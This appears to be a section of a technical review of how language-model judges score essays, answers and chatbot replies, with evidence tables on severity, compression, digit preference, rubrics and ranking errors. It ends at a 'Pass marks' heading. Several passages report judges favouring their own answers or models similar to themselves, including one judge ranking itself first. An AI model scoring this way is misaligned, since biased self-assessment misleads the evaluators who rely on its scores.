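The figures used to calculate each open-weight model's spread ratio also give its slope. Combining the slope with the model's mean error gives a rough estimate of the average score the model gives to essays that people scored 5, assuming a straight-line relationship between human and judge scores.

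| Judge | Total parameters (billions) | Rise in score per human point | Estimated average for essays people scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 0.19 | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30 | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 | 0.31 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 550 | 0.45 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 0.33 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 0.34 | 3.9 |
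| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 0.32 | 3.7 |

In three of the four families, the largest judge scores good essays higher than the smallest does. This is some of the most direct support for the claim that smaller judges underrate good outputs, but the reasons differ by family. DeepSeek-V4-Pro separates strong and weak essays hardly any better than V4-Flash, and it scores good essays higher almost entirely because it scores every essay higher. Nemotron-3-Ultra separates them much better than Nano, which raises a good essay's score by about half a point, but it is also more severe, which lowers the score by about 0.2 points.

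A fairly small judge, such as Gemma-4-31B, can do well. Its slope is 0.41 and its estimated average for these essays is 3.7, about the same as GLM-5.3's.

### How compression can pass for severity

A judge that gives its best guess scores weak outputs too high and strong outputs too low. These errors cancel, leaving the judge's average score equal to the human average, only if the scores move toward the average for the outputs being tested. A judge that sees one output at a time usually has no information about that average, so its scores may move toward another point, such as the middle of the scale.

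Suppose two judges score outputs from 1 to 5, and neither has any severity or leniency of its own (c = 0 in the model of a judge's score). Both pull scores toward the midpoint of 3, one strongly (b = 0.4) and the other slightly (b = 0.9).

| Average human score of the outputs | Average score from the judge with b = 0.4 | Average score from the judge with b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 3.48 | 4.08 |
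| 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2.0 | 2.60 | 2.10 |

The strongly compressed judge looks 0.6 points more severe on the good outputs and 0.5 points more lenient on the weak ones. If small judges compress more, an evaluator who tests judges only on good outputs will find that larger judges give higher scores, even if judge size has no effect on severity. A test set could easily contain only good outputs if capable models wrote them.

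More generally, if two judges pull scores toward the same point t, their averages differ by

(b₂ − b₁) × (average quality − t)

The more compressed judge therefore gives lower scores only when the outputs are better than t, which need not be the midpoint. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, for example, the judges' scores clustered near the top of a ten-point scale. Pulling scores toward a point that high raises the average unless the outputs are excellent.

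Telling the judge the average mark may not move t to the right place. Corsi and colleagues selected prompts for their three models that all included the university's distribution of marks. The models still marked too low on work that people gave more than about 60, and too high on work that people gave less. The human average was about 63.

Compression can look like severity, as it does with the invented judges, but it doesn't fully explain the low scores that Llama 3.1 8B gave the American essays in ASAP 2.0. Human scores for these essays average about 2.9, which is below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so a judge that only pulled scores toward the midpoint would score them too high on average, by about 0.3 points at b = 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored them 0.44 points too low with the full rubric and 0.66 too low with the short prompt, so it must also be severe.

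If Llama 70B compressed scores less than Llama 8B and nothing else differed, its average on these below-midpoint essays would be lower. With the full rubric, its average was about 0.4 points higher, so a difference in severity must account for the gap.

The 8B model can also be described as pulling scores toward about 2.1, which at b = 0.5 would produce exactly its mean error with the full rubric. A severe judge that compresses scores toward the middle and a judge that compresses them toward a low score can have identical averages at every level of quality. Under either description, compression toward the middle doesn't explain why the 8B model's average is low.

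### Errors in the human scores

The main objection is regression to the mean. Human scores contain errors too, so even a perfect judge would seem to underrate the outputs that people scored highest and overrate those they scored lowest.

Uto treats each human score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average that a whole population of raters would give. The reliability of the human scores, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from true scores. Outputs with a human score of h then have an average true score of

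mean + ρ(h − mean)

A perfect judge's average score therefore rises by only ρ for each one-point increase in the human score. Its correlation with the human scores and its spread ratio are both √ρ. By the usual measures, this judge compresses its scores.

Uto simulated 1,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 10, with two raters whose errors had a standard deviation of 2 points. The true scores had a QWK of 0.89 with the two raters' average, while the raters had a QWK of only 0.68 with each other. A judge can therefore agree with the raters' average more closely than the raters agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between two people as the upper limit.

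On ASAP 2.0, the QWK of 0.745 between human raters is a rough estimate of how reliable the scores are. By that estimate, error in the human scores explains about 0.8 points of the open-weight models' two-point shortfall on essays that people scored 6. It explains less if each reference score combines several raters' scores.

Dividing a judge's slope by the reliability gives its slope against true quality. For the median model this is 0.33 / 0.745, or about 0.44. An essay that is truly one point better scores less than half a point higher, so most of the compression comes from the judges.

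An experiment with different prompts supports this. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, compared a single judge with a system of several specialist judges. Without example essays in the prompt, the two setups gave a 5 to only 7.7% and 11.5% of the essays that people scored 5. With examples, both reached 30.8%. Examples cannot change errors in the human scores, so at least the part of the underrating that they removed came from the judges. However, the percentages fit a group of just 26 essays, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

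Idowu and Almasoud call the pattern "regression to the mean", but they also describe a non-statistical cause. Their system of specialists caps the overall score when one specialist finds a serious problem, so a mechanical flaw can hold down the score of an otherwise strong essay.

The British assignments are harder to interpret because each has only one official mark. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate errors in these marks from errors by the models. They cite an older study of psychology degrees in which first and second markers' marks correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory courses.

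If the reliability of the marks were 0.93, dividing the models' slopes by it would barely change them. If it were 0.47, the slopes would rise from 0.25–0.30 to 0.53–0.64. Some compression would remain, but human error would account for somewhat less than half of the apparent compression. The markers agreed even less in optional courses, so the correction there could be larger.

Sunkavalli's average errors on the Brazilian ENEM essays were +62 points for the weakest fifth and −216 for the strongest. The midpoint of those two errors is −77, close to the panel's overall mean error of −88, so it mostly reflects severity. The remaining 139 points in each direction come from both compression and regression to the mean, and the data cannot separate the two because each essay has only one human score.

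The older American ASAP essays allow a cleaner test, because Sunkavalli could sort them by the first rater's score and compare the judges' scores with the second rater's. The second rater's errors don't affect the sorting, so they should average out within each group.

As a control, Sunkavalli compared the first rater with the second in the same way. The first rater's scores are bound to look too high in the top group, because that rater's high scores put the essays there. Regression to the mean therefore makes the first rater seem to exaggerate differences between essays, which is the opposite of compression.

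On sets 1 and 7, where all eleven judges compressed their scores, the median slopes of judge error against quality were −14% and −27% of the score range, respectively. The control slopes on these sets were positive, as expected. Set 2 showed no compression. On set 8, which contains the long narratives, the median slope was +8% of the range, so most judges treated strong essays more generously than weak ones.

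The judges that compressed their scores on sets 1 and 7 ranged from the cheapest models to the most expensive, so compression does not require a weak judge. But the reversal on set 8 fits the idea that compression comes from inaccuracy. On that set, the best judge's scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.69, while the two human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.62.

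## What widens or narrows a judge's scores: score tokens, knowledge and the rubric

The spread of a judge's scores depends on more than its accuracy, since the essay judges used more of the scale than their accuracy justified. It also depends on how the evaluator's software reads the score, whether the judge knows enough to find mistakes, and what the rubric contains. Researchers have tested most of these causes by intervention, changing one thing and having the same judge rescore the same outputs. The evidence that judges favor models similar to themselves is weaker because it is correlational.

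### From probabilities to a score

A score from 1 to 5 is usually a single token, and at temperature 0 the judge writes the most likely digit. The software can instead average the digits, weighted by their probabilities, as Narayanan did with the summary judges. The table shows a made-up judge's probabilities for two answers.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely digit | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
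| Answer A | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4 | 4.3 |
| Answer B | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 4 | 3.4 |

The judge gives both answers a 4, although its probabilities lean toward 5 for answer A and toward 3 for answer B. The mean of the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities, keeps this difference.

But the mean can also narrow the scores. If a judge gives 60% to a 5, 30% to a 4 and 10% to a 3, it writes a 5, but the mean is 4.5. The mean reaches 5 only when the judge gives 100% to a 5. Using the mean therefore breaks ties but pulls scores away from the ends of the scale, so a spread ratio based on means is not comparable with one based on written scores.

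*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested both methods on pairs of responses with a known human preference. Each judge scored the two responses separately from 1 to 9. The judge earned one point for scoring the preferred response higher and half a point for a tie. These are the percentages when the judges gave a score without explaining it first.

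| Judge | RewardBench, most likely digit | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, most likely digit | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

Using the mean raised the three small judges' results by 7 to 10 points and GPT-4o's by 3 to 4. On MT-Bench, Llama's gap to GPT-4o shrank from 8.6 points to 1.7. So part of the small judges' apparent weakness came from discarding information in their probabilities.

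Breaking ties accounts for almost all of the gain. On RewardBench, Llama's most likely digit was the same for both responses in 35% of pairs, compared with 17% for GPT-4o. In Llama's tied pairs, the mean picked the better response 69% of the time. A tie counts as half a point, so replacing 0.5 with 0.69 in 35% of pairs adds 6.7 percentage points, close to the 7.1 in the table.

### Reasoning before the score

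Taking the mean of the score probabilities helps less when the judge explains its score first. After writing a short explanation, a judge usually puts most of its probability on one digit. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution for a single response fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale, and Llama's fell from 0.8 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that following one line of reasoning removes the judge's initial uncertainty.

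Asking the judge for an explanation lowered Llama's accuracy with the mean from 79.3% to 72.7%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. When judges scored responses, they did better with the mean if they gave no explanation in 30 of 40 cases. An explanation usually helped when judges picked the better of two responses instead of scoring them.

These results concern the judge's uncertainty about a single response, not the spread of its scores across responses. A judge could become certain about every response and still use the whole scale, so the experiment does not show that reasoning causes compression. The judges also predate models trained to reason at length. Lin had one of these newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, grade the same answer several times. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high reduced the standard deviation of its scores from 0.080 to 0.038 of full marks without changing their average.

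### Preferences for particular digits

Some judges favor certain digits whatever the quality of the text they are rating. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Llama and Qwen2.5 models rated the coherence of SummEval summaries on four five-point scales (0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7). On the 2 to 6 scale, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters mostly gave 4s, while Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion mostly gave 2s. Because 4 is the middle of that scale and 2 is the bottom, favoring one digit makes the Llama scores look compressed and the Qwen scores look severe.

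On the scale from 0 to 4, the Qwen models again favored 2, now the midpoint, while human raters most often gave a 3. This bias weakened as model size increased from 3 to 14 billion parameters but did not disappear. The result is some of the most direct evidence that small judges cluster their scores near the middle, though it comes from one model family and one version of the scale.

The paper reduces the preference by subtracting a smaller model's probabilities from the judge's, on a logarithmic scale. Each digit gets the value

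log p(judge) − λ log p(smaller model)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a judge gives 50% to a 2 and 40% to a 3, while a smaller model from the same family gives 70% and 15%. With λ = 0.5, the correction divides each of the judge's probabilities by the square root of the smaller model's. The 2 gets 0.50/0.84, or 0.60, and the 3 gets 0.40/0.39, or 1.03, so the judge's score changes from 2 to 3. The preference that both models have largely cancels out, and what remains is mostly what the larger model detected in the summary.

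Subtracting the 3-billion-parameter model from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge raised the judge's rank correlation with human scores from 0.392 to 0.438, averaged over the four scales. Most of the gain came from the unusual scales. The correlation rose from 0.313 to 0.426 on the 2-to-6 scale but stayed at 0.47 on the common 1-to-5 scale. Subtracting the 7-billion model instead lowered the correlation on the 1-to-5 scale to 0.28, probably because that model is a fairly good judge itself, so the subtraction removed useful information along with the bias.

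Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured digit preferences without a second model by asking five judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters for a random number within the score range. A judge with no preference would give every number the same probability, but Llama 3.1 8B favored the highest number and Gemma 2 9B favored both ends. The preferences changed when the prompt also described the scoring task. The researchers then lowered the probabilities of the favored digits and raised those of the others, using a small human-scored sample to set the strength of the correction.

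With the task description included, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for summary coherence and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Much of the second gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the average barely changed (0.13 to 0.14).

Digit preference does not explain why the helpfulness scores clustered at 3. Four of the five judges gave most answers a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the most common human score was 4. When asked for random numbers, the judges rarely favored 3, so correcting for digit preference made a 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues believe the clustering came from the models' limited ability.

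The numbers assigned to a rubric's levels affect larger judges' scores too. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversing the numbering changed more scores than repeating the original prompt in 34 of 35 judge-benchmark combinations, even with the scores converted back to the original scale. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 80.8% when the numbering was reversed. Some of these changes may come from confusion about an unfamiliar scale rather than a preference for certain digits.

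### What the judge knows

A judge that doesn't know the right answer will have trouble spotting a wrong one. Suppose half the answers in a set contain an error, and a judge accepts every answer in which it finds none. A judge that notices 40% of the errors accepts 80% of the answers, while one that notices 90% accepts 55%. The more able judge gives a lower average score and separates good answers from bad ones much better. On tasks like this, greater ability should therefore make judges stricter, contrary to the claim that larger judges give higher scores.

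*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models solve problems with how well they judge solutions. Eleven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each then compared its own answers with those of seven other models. On pairs with exactly one correct answer, models that solved more problems also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming.

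The study's design produces some of this correlation. One answer in every pair was the judge's own, so a judge that always chose its own answer would be right whenever it had solved the problem. Strong models often chose their own answer even when it was wrong. Qwen2.5 72B did so 86% of the time on mathematics problems that it got wrong and the other model got right. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

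*RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence because it experimentally changed the analysis behind each score. Judges normally wrote their own analysis of a response, then scored the response from 1 to 10. In a second condition, they scored it using GPT-4o's analysis instead. The table shows how often each judge's scores led to the same preference between two responses as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores.

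| Judge | With its own analysis | With GPT-4o's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 36.4% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 45.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.0% | 63.4% |

Giving the Qwen judges GPT-4o's analysis reduced the gap between the smallest and largest from 26 points to 5. GPT-4o itself agreed with Claude on 60.7% of pairs. The small judges may have copied GPT-4o's opinion from its analysis, but the result still suggests that their main weakness was in producing an analysis rather than in turning one into a score.

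That seems to conflict with the probe experiment on small Qwen3 models, where much of the weakness came from turning internal information into a correct verdict. The difference may be due to the tasks, since the Qwen3 models checked one criterion at a time, while the judges here had to work out what a good response to an open-ended request should contain.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

If a judge would have made the same mistake as the model it is scoring, it is likely to accept the answer. To test this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how often they give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong answers:

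similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If we didn't adjust for it, any two highly accurate models would seem similar just because both are usually right.

Nine judges then marked free-text answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without seeing the official answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjustment for those models' accuracy. The adjusted correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 to 0.65 for the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the three with 70 or 72 billion. So the bias seems to weaken with size, although Gemma 2 27B, at 0.65, was no less biased than Gemma 2 9B.

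Qwen2.5 72B, acting as judge, marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% and Llama 51%. The judge was lenient toward both models, reversed their order and narrowed the gap between them from 10 points to 4. The size of the leniency is uncertain because the two formats are not equally difficult.

Goel and colleagues did not change a judge's similarity to a model while holding everything else constant, so something else about similar models, such as their writing style, could explain part of the correlation.

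### Giving the judge the official answer

An official answer can make up for much of what a judge doesn't know. Lin tested this with 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, in eight subjects from mathematics to Chinese. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, extracted each question and its rubric from the published documents. The rubric included the official answer and the marking criteria where available.

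The main judges were two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. These six configurations also each wrote one answer sheet. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers as checks, and each judge graded all eight sheets three times. The blank sheet always received zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

Lin attributed 0.2% of the variance in scores to differences between judges across these six configurations, and another 4.3% to judges disagreeing about particular answers. Six configurations of two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then graded every sheet once and gave nearly the same scores. Across all twelve configurations, average scores ranged from 0.845 to 0.889 of full marks. The three Opus 5 configurations gave the lowest averages, which would fit with more able judges finding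 more faults, but the differences are small.

To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin removed it in stages for 12 of the questions and had the six cheaper judges regrade the answers. Reliability here means the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if judges are interchangeable and 0 if scores depend only on the judge and chance.

- With the full rubric, reliability was 0.880.
- Without the criteria and score levels, but with the official answer, it was 0.888, and scores rose by only 0.016 of full marks.
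- Without the official answer as well, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks.

Removing the official answer also narrowed the scores. On the five questions where the answers clearly differed in quality, the spread between the six writers' scores fell to a median of 68% of its original value. It stayed the same or grew slightly on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves, but fell to about a third on questions they could check only against the official answer. Reasoning effort, which had made almost no difference before, now brought the judges' scores somewhat closer to those they gave with the full rubric. So a lack of knowledge caused both leniency and compression in this experiment.

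The result does not extend easily to essays. Even with a rubric of 26 score levels, the judges' scores for the six models' essays differed by at most 4% of full marks. The essays may really have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Lin used no human raters, so the data cannot show which is true or whether any of the scores were accurate.

The study is also small. Its six main judges are only two models at different settings, and the test without official answers covers 12 questions, three of which never had an official answer. Luna and Sonnet 5 are cheap only compared with Sol and Opus 5, so the results provide little evidence about judges with a few billion parameters.

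*Climate Finance Bench* (2025) suggests that very small judges are still at a disadvantage when given the official answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared 330 answers with official ones and marked each as correct, incomplete or incorrect. On a loose measure that gave credit for both "correct" and "incomplete", Llama matched human markers on 280 answers and Claude on 277. When only "correct" earned credit, Llama matched on 179 and Claude on 227. Llama recognized roughly right answers about as well as Claude did, but was worse at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

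### When the official answer makes judges too strict

A judge can compare an answer with the official one most easily when the answer is a number. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a test based on Korean university entrance examinations, GPT-5 graded answers to mathematics problems using the official answers. Its verdicts matched those of a simple rule-based program in 99.31% of the cases the program could check.

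An official answer can instead make a judge severe when correct answers can take many forms. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language-model judge marked GPT-4o's responses to legal questions that came with official answers. The judge passed 62.1% of the responses, while human markers passed 72.0%. In 10.8% of cases it rejected a response that the human markers accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. It tended to reject responses that were accurate but not specific enough.

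*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a related problem in which judges give low scores to correct answers that the official answer omits. Averaging several judges does not help, because they all rely on the same incomplete answer. A shared official answer can therefore lead judges of different sizes to agree on a wrong score.

### Detailed rubrics and checklists

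Many tasks have no official answer, so evaluators try to help the judge by giving it detailed criteria. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) compared a prompt that only named the quality to rate, such as coherence, with one that also defined it and described each score level. The table shows the average correlation with human scores across eight datasets.

| Judge | Name only | Full rubric |
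|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.367 | 0.334 |

The full rubric nearly closed the gap between the two Llama models, possibly because larger models have already learned what people mean by coherence, while smaller ones benefit from a definition. But Phi-3 Medium did worse with the full rubric, so more detail does not help every judge. These results are correlations, so they do not show whether the rubric changed the spread of the scores.

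A checklist goes further by dividing the judgment into small steps. In *RocketEval*, GPT-4o writes five to ten yes-or-no questions for each user request. For a request about the date 15 days after Christmas 2024, one question is whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025". A small judge then answers each question separately. For each answer, *RocketEval* divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then averages the results into a score.

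Using the probabilities matters because small judges often answer inconsistently. When Wei and colleagues asked Qwen2 1.5B each checklist question three times, it changed its answer on more than half of the questions.

The next table shows how often judges matched human preferences on MT-Bench. The middle column gives the results for judges using the same checklist for every request, with six general questions about qualities such as accuracy and depth.

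| Judge | Own analysis and score | General checklist | Checklist for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

Llama 3 8B came close to GPT-4o, which agreed with people 66.6% of the time without a checklist. The general checklist made the two largest judges in the table worse, which suggests that they gained from the specific content of GPT-4o's questions and not from the yes-or-no format. That content can include the right answer, as in the date example, so a checklist works partly like an official answer. Qwen2.5 1.5B got about half of its improvement with the general checklist, perhaps because averaged probabilities produce fewer ties than whole-number scores. Llama 3.2 1B hardly improved with either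 checklist, so some judges may be too weak even for yes-or-no questions.

### The choice of scale

A scale with more levels does not reduce compression if the judge keeps returning to the same few numbers. Wang and colleagues replaced their nine-point scale with one of 99 points. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 20% of pairs, slightly more than the 17% on the shorter scale. When they instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and rounded the result to a whole number, only 3% of pairs tied on the longer scale. The probabilities thus contained finer distinctions than the most likely score alone.

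In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0-to-5 scale and lowest on the 0-to-10 scale. Every scale allowed fractions, so the number of available levels does not explain the difference. The result is weak support for a general rule, because each of the six benchmarks contributed only 25 items and a different scale did best on MT-Bench.

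In the same study, the six models also scored much larger samples. Each model's scores were consistent across the three scales on fairly objective tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are. Scores for chatbot answers and summaries were less consistent, especially those from the weaker judges.

### Scoring several items together

A judge that scores one item at a time has nothing to compare it with. To test whether comparison widens the spread of scores, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini rate the S&P 500 chief executives in groups of three and five as well as one at a time. The group ratings were significantly more spread out than the individual ones. Groups of five produced slightly more spread than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant.

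They also replaced labels such as "Meets Expectations" with explicit fifths, so that a 5 meant the best 20% of chief executives and a 1 the worst 20%. When executives were rated one at a time, this raised the standard deviation of the scores from about 0.54 to 0.77, calculated from the published percentages. If each score had gone to exactly a fifth of the executives, the standard deviation would have been 1.41. The average rating also rose, because the extra spread came mostly from high scores. Even when executives were rated in groups of five with the new labels, only 0.8% received a 1.

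One reason may be that the prompt gave only each executive's name and company. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that GPT-5-mini learned from mostly positive writing about leaders to avoid harsh ratings. In a second experiment, it rated job applications written to preset levels of quality. When it rated five together and was given a target distribution, its scores came close to that distribution. So the model can give low scores when differences in quality are clear.

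A third experiment gave the model noisy but objective measurements of people's work. Its ratings were not lenient and came close to the statistically best estimates, closer than human raters' ratings did. This supports the idea that compression depends partly on the evidence in the prompt. All three experiments used one model, so they do not show whether small judges would benefit more than large ones.

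Group scoring also has a drawback when scores must be comparable across groups. An average application could score lower next to four strong ones than next to four weak ones, even if the judge ranks the applications within each group correctly.

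## What these errors do to evaluations, and which can be corrected

How much harm a judge's errors do depends on how the evaluator uses the scores. A judge that scores everything half a point too low can still rank chatbots correctly, but it will fail essays that deserve to pass. Evaluators can correct some errors afterwards by comparing the judge's scores with human scores on a small set of outputs, called an anchor set.

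### Ranking systems

If one judge scores every system, neither a constant shift nor compression changes the order of the average scores, but compression shrinks the gaps between them. Suppose two chatbots' answers average 3.8 and 4.2 in quality, and each chatbot's answers vary with a standard deviation of 1. A judge with b = 0.5 halves the gap to 0.2 points. It also halves the variation in scores among each chatbot's answers, so without noise the evaluator would need no more answers to tell the chatbots apart. But compression doesn't shrink the noise in the judge's scores. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the compressed judge needs about 40% more answers than an uncompressed judge with the same noise.

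Rounding can do more damage. Suppose one chatbot's answers all have a quality of 4.2 and another's all have a quality of 4.8. An accurate judge that rounds to whole numbers gives the first chatbot 4s and the second 5s. A judge that halves each answer's distance from 3 before rounding gets 3.6 and 3.9, so it gives both chatbots 4s.

Something close to this happened in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026). Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and each model then scored all the answers, including its own, from 1 to 10. They did the same with 50 simulated conversations about mental health from the MindEval test, scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the lowest and highest average score each judge gave to any of the five models.

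| Judge | MT-Bench, lowest to highest | Gap | MindEval, lowest to highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.87 to 8.02 | 0.15 | 3.26 to 4.04 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.39 to 9.06 | 0.67 | 3.38 to 4.67 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.09 to 8.67 | 2.58 | 2.32 to 4.05 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.16 to 9.88 | 2.72 | 1.69 to 4.72 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.99 to 8.68 | 2.69 | 1.74 to 4.84 | 3.10 |

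The 7B judge separated the models least on both tests, which supports the claim that small judges compress their scores. On MT-Bench, the gap between its average scores for the models was about as large as the uncertainty in a single average, so its ranking means very little. It put itself in a tie for first place, although the five judges together ranked it last. On MindEval, the Llama and Qwen judges gave the weakest model more than 3.2, while the other three gave it between 1.7 and 2.3. The judges come from five companies, so size may not be the cause of these differences. There are also no human scores to compare against, so some of the larger judges may be exaggerating the gaps.

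A longer test doesn't remove a judge's bias. When one judge scores one answer to each of n questions, Zhu and colleagues write the variance of a model's average score as

(question variance + answer variance + residual variance) / n + judge variance

For GPT-5.2's answers on MT-Bench, the three variances in parentheses add up to 1.27 and the judge variance is 0.34. Dividing 1.27 by the 80 questions gives only 0.016, so differences between judges account for about 96% of the total variance. Ten times as many questions would reduce the 0.016 to 0.0016 and leave the judge variance unchanged. The judges' share was above 94% for all five models.

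Severity that applies equally to every model cancels out of a ranking, so the 94% figure doesn't mean that a ranking is 94% chance. But some of the bias depended on the model being judged. In repeated samples with five judge calls per question, using a single judge gave a different top model from the full panel 51% of the time. Rotating the five judges across the answers cut this to 20% with the same number of calls. On MindEval, rotation cut it from 20% to zero. Rotation works because each judge scores the same number of answers from every model, so the average differences between judges cancel. These comparisons used the panel's own average as the reference, so they would not detect a bias that all five judges share.

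In theory, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a judge marks 100 such questions using its own answers, and 80 of those answers are right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the judge also gives A credit for the 15 questions they both get wrong, and B for the 5 they both get wrong. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Real models' errors overlap less neatly, but the example shows why a bias that depends on the model is more dangerous than equal severity toward all models.

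### The same order with different findings

Two judges can agree on a ranking and still support different conclusions. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight chatbots respond to a user who becomes emotionally attached to them. A language model played the user in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. In some conversations, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as human, bonded with it, depended on it, or did all three. In the control conversations, the user did none of these.

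Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each scored every reply on seven criteria from 0 (keeps boundaries) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment). Claude gave 52.4% of replies a 0, while GPT-5.2 gave only 8.9% a 0 and mostly gave 1s.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 1.26 |
| Average score in control conversations | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Highest chatbot average divided by lowest | 7.1 | 2.4 |
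| Significant results, all 160 tests | 128 | 78 |
| Significant results, 24 main tests | 22 | 12 |

The judges' two rankings of the eight chatbots had a rank correlation of 0.98. But the judges' scores led to different conclusions in 10 of the 24 main tests of whether each kind of pressure raised the matching score for each chatbot. In 7 of the 24, the effects had opposite signs.

The fall in the ratio from 7.1 to 2.4 is weak evidence of compression, because adding 0.66 points, the average difference between the judges, to both ends of Claude's range would alone reduce the ratio to about 2.1. A constant shift can't explain the changed test results, though, because each test compares conversations under pressure with control conversations scored by the same judge.

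Singh and colleagues attribute the changes to a floor effect. GPT-5.2 rarely used the bottom of the scale, so control conversations started from a higher score and left less room for scores to rise. The likely source is a rubric clause that scores ordinary empathy toward a distressed user as 1 instead of 0. Singh and colleagues meant the clause for three of the seven criteria, but GPT-5.2 seems to have applied it to all of them.

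This may also explain the reversed effects. If GPT-5.2 gave a 1 to ordinary replies and a 0 only to open refusals, a chatbot that firmly resisted pressure would score lower under pressure than in a control conversation.

The usual check on a judge, correlating its scores with another judge's across all conversations, would have missed the problem. The two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but the correlation averaged only 0.47 among conversations with the same chatbot. The higher figure came mostly from large differences between chatbots, while the tests depended on differences within each one. Both judges are leading commercial models, so the result is a reason for caution when changing judges, but it isn't evidence about the effect of model size. No people scored the conversations, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

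### Pass marks

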